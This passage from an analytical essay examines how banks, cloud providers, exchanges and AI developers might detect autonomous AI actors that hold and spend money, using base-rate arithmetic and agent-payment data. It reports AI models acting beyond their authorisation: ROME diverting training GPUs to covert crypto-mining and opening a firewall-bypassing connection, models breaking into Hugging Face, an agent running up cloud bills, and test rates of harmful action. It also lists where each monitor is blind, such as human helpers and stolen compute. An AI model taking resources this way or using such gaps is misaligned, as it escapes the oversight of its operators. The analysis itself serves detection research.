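| The program wrongly flags one legitimate agent in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| AI actors run 1,000 accounts and the program wrongly flags one legitimate agent in 100,000 | 990 | 100 | 91% |
| There are no AI actors | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |

The 1,000 accounts could belong to ten AI actors with 100 accounts each. Investigators would then need to confirm only one account per actor and could look for the rest by chaining. Spreading money across many accounts could therefore make an AI actor easier to find.

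Nobody knows the real base rate, and the last row may be the accurate one today. Investigators couldn't find out by counting alerts. Even if they knew the program's error rate exactly, the number of false alerts would vary by about 100 in either direction by chance, far more than the ten true alerts.

### How much AI agents spend

The figure of 10 million legitimate agents is also invented, and the real number is hard to establish. The best public data come from x402, a system that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025 so that software could pay for online services. A website responds to an agent's request with a price, the agent's wallet signs a payment, and the website provides the service. The agent needs no account with the seller, and no person has to approve the payment.

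*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (FintecDaily, 2026) reports that 87 percent of these payments were for between 0.01 and 10 cents.

Many of these payments may not have come from AI agents. A simple script that buys a weather report every hour uses x402 in the same way and leaves the same record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on three blockchains. Hodge then excluded wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten customers, which cut the dollar total by about half.

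Hodge then estimated how much of the remaining $25.6 million came from agents. A loose test counted a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. A strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer to have either joined a public register of agents or paid more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5 percent of the money, or about $1.9 million, under the loose test and 0.6 percent, or about $150,000, under the strict one. Both estimates assume that an agent's payments vary, so they would miss an agent that always bought the same service.

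Other counts differ even more. Visa puts x402's total at about $15.0 million after adjustments. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment with the same technical form and found that almost all the money in August went through a single bridge, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains. Agents accounted for only on the order of $10,000. These figures also exclude what agents buy with cards.

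Hodge could see every payment but could only narrow the agents' share to within a factor of about 12. Finding an AI actor would require a finer distinction between individual agents.

### Behaviour that might set an AI actor apart

Spending on computing power is the most obvious sign to look for, because an AI has to run on something, but legitimate agents buy computing power too. The largest category in Chainalysis's breakdown of payments on Base was the use of AI models, which run on the seller's computers. Businesses can also spend heavily by accident. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $1.8 million bill at Amazon that nobody noticed for nearly five months. Large bills can also result from theft. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (Wiggers) describes a three-person agency that received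 a $14,000 bill for one day after attackers took its access keys and used them to run Claude.

The value of this sign depends on what kind of account the AI actor uses. Suppose 90 percent of AI actors spend most of their income on computing. If 30 percent of legitimate agents do the same, the likelihood ratio is 3, so a flag raises the chance that an account belongs to an AI actor from one in a million to three in a million. If only one personal account in 10,000 does so, the ratio is 9,000, and an AI actor using somebody's personal account would stand out much more than one among other agents. Even then, searching 50 million personal accounts for ten AI actors would flag about 5,000 innocent people, such as freelance programmers, along with nine of the AI actors.

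Activity at all hours separates software from people better than it separates one agent from another. A person has to sleep, so a personal account that makes purchases around the clock for weeks probably has software behind it. But businesses pay bills overnight, and fraudsters automate their payments. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of x402, considered whether exact timing might reveal more. A real customer's needs vary, so payments at perfectly regular intervals suggest a script that exists only to generate activity. However, a legitimate agent can also work to a fixed schedule, and an AI actor that bought things when it needed them would have irregular timing, like a real customer.

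Investigators of cryptocurrency fraud often look for groups of wallets that receive money from the same source and become active together. Fraudsters create such groups to fake trading or collect rewards meant for many different users. But Ling and colleagues point out that companies that provide wallets for AI agents also fund all their customers' agents from one source. Of the 136.7 million payments in their data, 64 percent were between wallets connected by signs such as a shared source of money. Another 21 percent were payments that wallets made to themselves or that moved in a closed loop. A rule that flagged every connected group would therefore flag much of the system.

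Income without human spending may be a more useful sign. An AI has no use for groceries or holidays, so a personal account with a steady income and no spending on either would look odd. But an account that someone keeps only for savings or freelance work can look the same, as can that of a money mule, someone who lets criminals move money through their account. Company accounts don't normally show groceries, so the bank would have to look for missing wages or office rent instead, and a one-person online business may pay neither. A legitimate AI agent's wallet wouldn't show any human spending either.

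Ling and colleagues found one test that still works when all the customers are software, which is to check whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's control. Someone who fakes demand usually sends the money back to where it started, so the test is good at exposing fake payments. However, it would not flag an AI actor that bought real computing from a real company.

An AI actor differs from a legitimate agent in that nobody authorised its spending. Payments don't show whether spending was authorised unless the agent belongs to a scheme that records its owner's permission. Without such a record, two agents could buy the same services from the same sellers for the same amounts, one for its owner and the other for itself, and no analysis of those payments could distinguish them.

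### What raised the alarm when AI systems took resources

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case of unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during the training of ROME, a model trained to write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

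The team suspected a setup mistake or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with the model's logs and found that the alerts matched episodes in which the model had been using tools and running code. The model had diverted graphics processors to mining. It had also once opened a connection to an outside address, and that connection could bypass the firewall's checks on incoming traffic. The model had not been instructed to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

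The behaviour raised the alarm, but it didn't show that an AI was responsible. Trend Micro has described criminals who hijack Alibaba's servers to mine cryptocurrency, using malware that can disable the security software. The traffic from ROME's servers could easily have come from such criminals. The team could rule this out only because it had its own logs of what the model was doing.

Defenders can stop an intruder without knowing that it is an AI. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's models two days after they broke in, when it didn't yet know where the attack came from. A bank could similarly freeze an account for suspected fraud without knowing who or what was using it. The freeze would protect the money, but investigators who took the case for ordinary fraud might not look for the AI's other accounts.

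In another episode, someone did notice an AI agent's activity because of a payment. In May 2026 a person gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyists' computer network. The agent rented five large servers and other equipment, then repeatedly duplicated the setup. Its owner noticed a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531, according to InfoQ (2026). Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

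The agent had permission to use the account, so this was overspending rather than theft, but it still shows how useful an account holder can be in spotting bad charges. The owner knew at once that the charge was wrong, whereas the card company would have seen a customer paying a well-known cloud provider. Cloud bills lag behind use, however, so the warning came after a day of spending. An AI actor with its own wallet would have no owner to notice the charge.

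No bank's monitoring flagged any of these cases, partly because banks had so little to see. ROME took computing power without buying it, and Claude Mythos 5 never obtained any money. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how well bank monitoring would work, but they suggest that an AI actor's first theft may be of computing power rather than money.

### How distinctive are an AI's needs?

An AI actor could still be easier to find than a terrorist cell. A cell spends money on rent, food and air fares, as millions of other people do, and a terrorist with savings can wait for years without doing anything unusual. An AI needs computing power whenever it runs, and a large model needs specialised processors that relatively few people rent. It can save money by running less often, but it can't run without those processors.

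An AI's makers can also study how it behaves, which nobody could do with the September 11 hijackers. The makers could give a model a wallet in a simulated economy, run it thousands of times with different goals, and record every payment. Investigators could then train software on many labelled examples. Such examples made a big difference in Project Hertha and could here too.

Anthropic has already done something similar for hacking, by building simulated tests that recreated parts of its models' break-ins. In one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, which is often enough to make the behaviour easy to study. There seems to be no published test of this kind for how an AI would spend its own money.

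These results might not last. In the same tests, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way only about 30 percent of the time. The lower rate is good for safety, but software trained to recognise one model's habits could miss those of its successor, and developers release new models every few months.

It is also unclear how well simulated behaviour predicts real behaviour. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Its testing before release had not revealed that Mythos 5 would behave as it did in the original incident. Researchers can check a method for detecting terrorist financing against a few real cases, but there are almost no real cases of AI actors with money.

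A human helper is an even bigger problem for a bank. Suppose someone sets up a small software company, pays the cloud bill from its account and lets the AI do the company's work. The bank would see a software company that buys computing. If the company's payments look like those of genuine companies, better software couldn't tell them apart, just as it couldn't separate a hijacker from students with identical records. The AI could also steal its computing, as ROME did, which would leave no purchase for the bank to find.

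The argument from an AI's needs is strong, but it applies mainly to companies that can see the computing. A cloud company can see that a customer is running specialised processors day and night, while a bank sees only an ordinary payment to a cloud company.

### Banks, exchanges, cloud companies and developers

The best place to look is therefore wherever someone can see both what the AI does and what it pays for. Looking in any one of the four main candidate places would miss some AI actors entirely.

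| Who searches | What they can see | How they could check an alert | Which AI actors they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The model's actions and often its written reasoning | Read the rest of the transcript | Copies running on other people's computers |
| A cloud company | Processor use, network traffic and who pays the bill | Ask the customer what the machines are for | Those on hijacked or privately owned machines |
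| A cryptocurrency exchange | Its customers' identities and trades, plus public ledgers | Ask the customer to explain the money | Those that never use an exchange |
| A bank | A customer's income, spending and past behaviour | Ask the customer about the payments | Those that use only cryptocurrency, or a helper's ordinary-looking account |

Anthropic's search of its 481 million transcripts is the best demonstration of what a developer can do. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review again found the four known incidents, which involved seven test runs.

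Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, a far lower base rate than ten AI actors among 10 million agents. The first scan removed 98 percent of the transcripts, but even if all seven runs survived it, they were only about one in 1.3 million of those that remained. The second stage did most of the narrowing, which was possible because a transcript contains far more information than a bank statement, including the model's instructions, its actions and its explanations of them.

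But a developer can miss cases even in its own files. Anthropic's first review overlooked a set of transcripts involving internet access, including those of the fourth incident. Anthropic also has no independent count of how many incidents its final search missed.

Cloud companies probably have the next best chance of noticing such an AI, because they can start with a much smaller group. Suppose 100,000 customers rent enough specialised processors to run a large model, and ten of them are AI actors. A program that catches 99 percent of the AI actors and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other customers would produce about ten true alerts and 100 false ones, so about one alert in 11 would be right. Staff could call all 110 customers in a few days. This assumes that the AI actors rent their machines under separate accounts, and that the program works as well on cloud customers as on the accounts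 in the earlier example, which nobody has shown. An AI running inside an innocent customer's account would be harder to spot, but that customer would have a good reason to help.

Cryptocurrency exchanges are less likely to notice an AI actor. Their main advantage is access to public ledgers, but these don't show whether a payment came from an agent or a script. x402 payments are usually made in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value. An AI actor that earned and spent stablecoins might never need to exchange them for ordinary money. An exchange would have a better chance of noticing the AI actor if it had to convert stolen cryptocurrency or pay a helper in dollars.

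Existing payment controls may also be badly suited to AI agents. The x402 payments in Hodge's data averaged about 26 cents. Hodge warns that such payments fall below nearly every limit on value and exceed nearly every limit on the number of transactions, so a monitoring system may ignore an agent's spending or flag all of it. There seems to be no public test of how banks' monitoring handles AI agents.

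Banks are probably least likely to find an AI actor that operates through a company or a willing helper. They have a much better chance if it takes over an ordinary customer's account, because they can look for a sudden change in spending, as they do with card fraud, and ask the customer about it. This works only if the bank reaches the real customer and the AI actor doesn't control the phone number or email address on file.
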